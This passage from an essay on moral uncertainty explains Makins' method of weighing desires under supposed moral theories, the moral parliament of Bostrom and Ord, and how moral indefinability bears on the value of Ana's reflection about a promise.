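Makins suggests that the lottery winner ask how much she would want an option if she supposed a theory to be true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. Suppose that on the impartial theory she would want to help the charity with a strength of 100 and her family with a strength of 60, because she would still love her relatives. On the other theory, the figures are 40 and 100. The charity then scores 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64 and the family scores 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 100 = 84. The figures all measure the strength of her desires, so she doesn't need a common unit for the theories. She can also suppose that lying is simply forbidden and ask how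 much she would then want to tell a friend the painful truth about his singing.

The philosopher Richard Bradley thinks comparing desires formed under different suppositions is a confusion. Makins replies that people do it all the time. For example, someone may want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it is raining. A more serious difficulty for Ana is that the method takes the strengths of her desires as given. If she used moral theories to find out how much she should care about a promise, she would first have to know how much she would care.

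In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an alternative that he had developed with Ord, in which the agent imagines a parliament. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, so the lottery winner's parliament has 40 delegates for the impartial theory and 60 for the other. A theory with tiny credence gets only a few delegates, even if its stakes are enormous. The delegates bargain before they vote. The impartial delegates might support the family's claims on the winner's time in return for most of the money. To stop a bare majority from ignoring everyone else, Bostrom has the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes actually wins. But someone has to write the parliament's rules, and different theories can support different rules. The delegates could vote on the rules,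 but they would need a rule for that vote too.

All these methods use credences in moral theories, which make sense if one of the theories is true or if reflection would lead the agent to one of them. Neither may hold for Ana. If moral indefinability is correct, or if the outcome of her reflection depends on the order in which she reads, then a credence of 0.5 that the promise "really" deserves a weight of 0.75 isn't a credence in anything that could be true or false. She could predict which weight she will end up with, for instance by tossing a coin to decide which book to read first, but she wouldn't be estimating what the weight should have been.

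Whether the promise has a correct weight affects what she should do next. Suppose it does, and the weight is equally likely to be 0.75 or 0.25. If she acts now, either option has an expected value of 5. If she first finds out the weight, she can choose an act worth 7.5, so she should be willing to give up as much as 2.5 to find out. Now suppose there is no correct weight, and reading the books would only lead her to adopt one. Whichever book she reads first, she will choose an act that she then values at 7.5, and she will be glad she read them. But by the values she has today, both acts are still worth 5, so reading gains her nothing.
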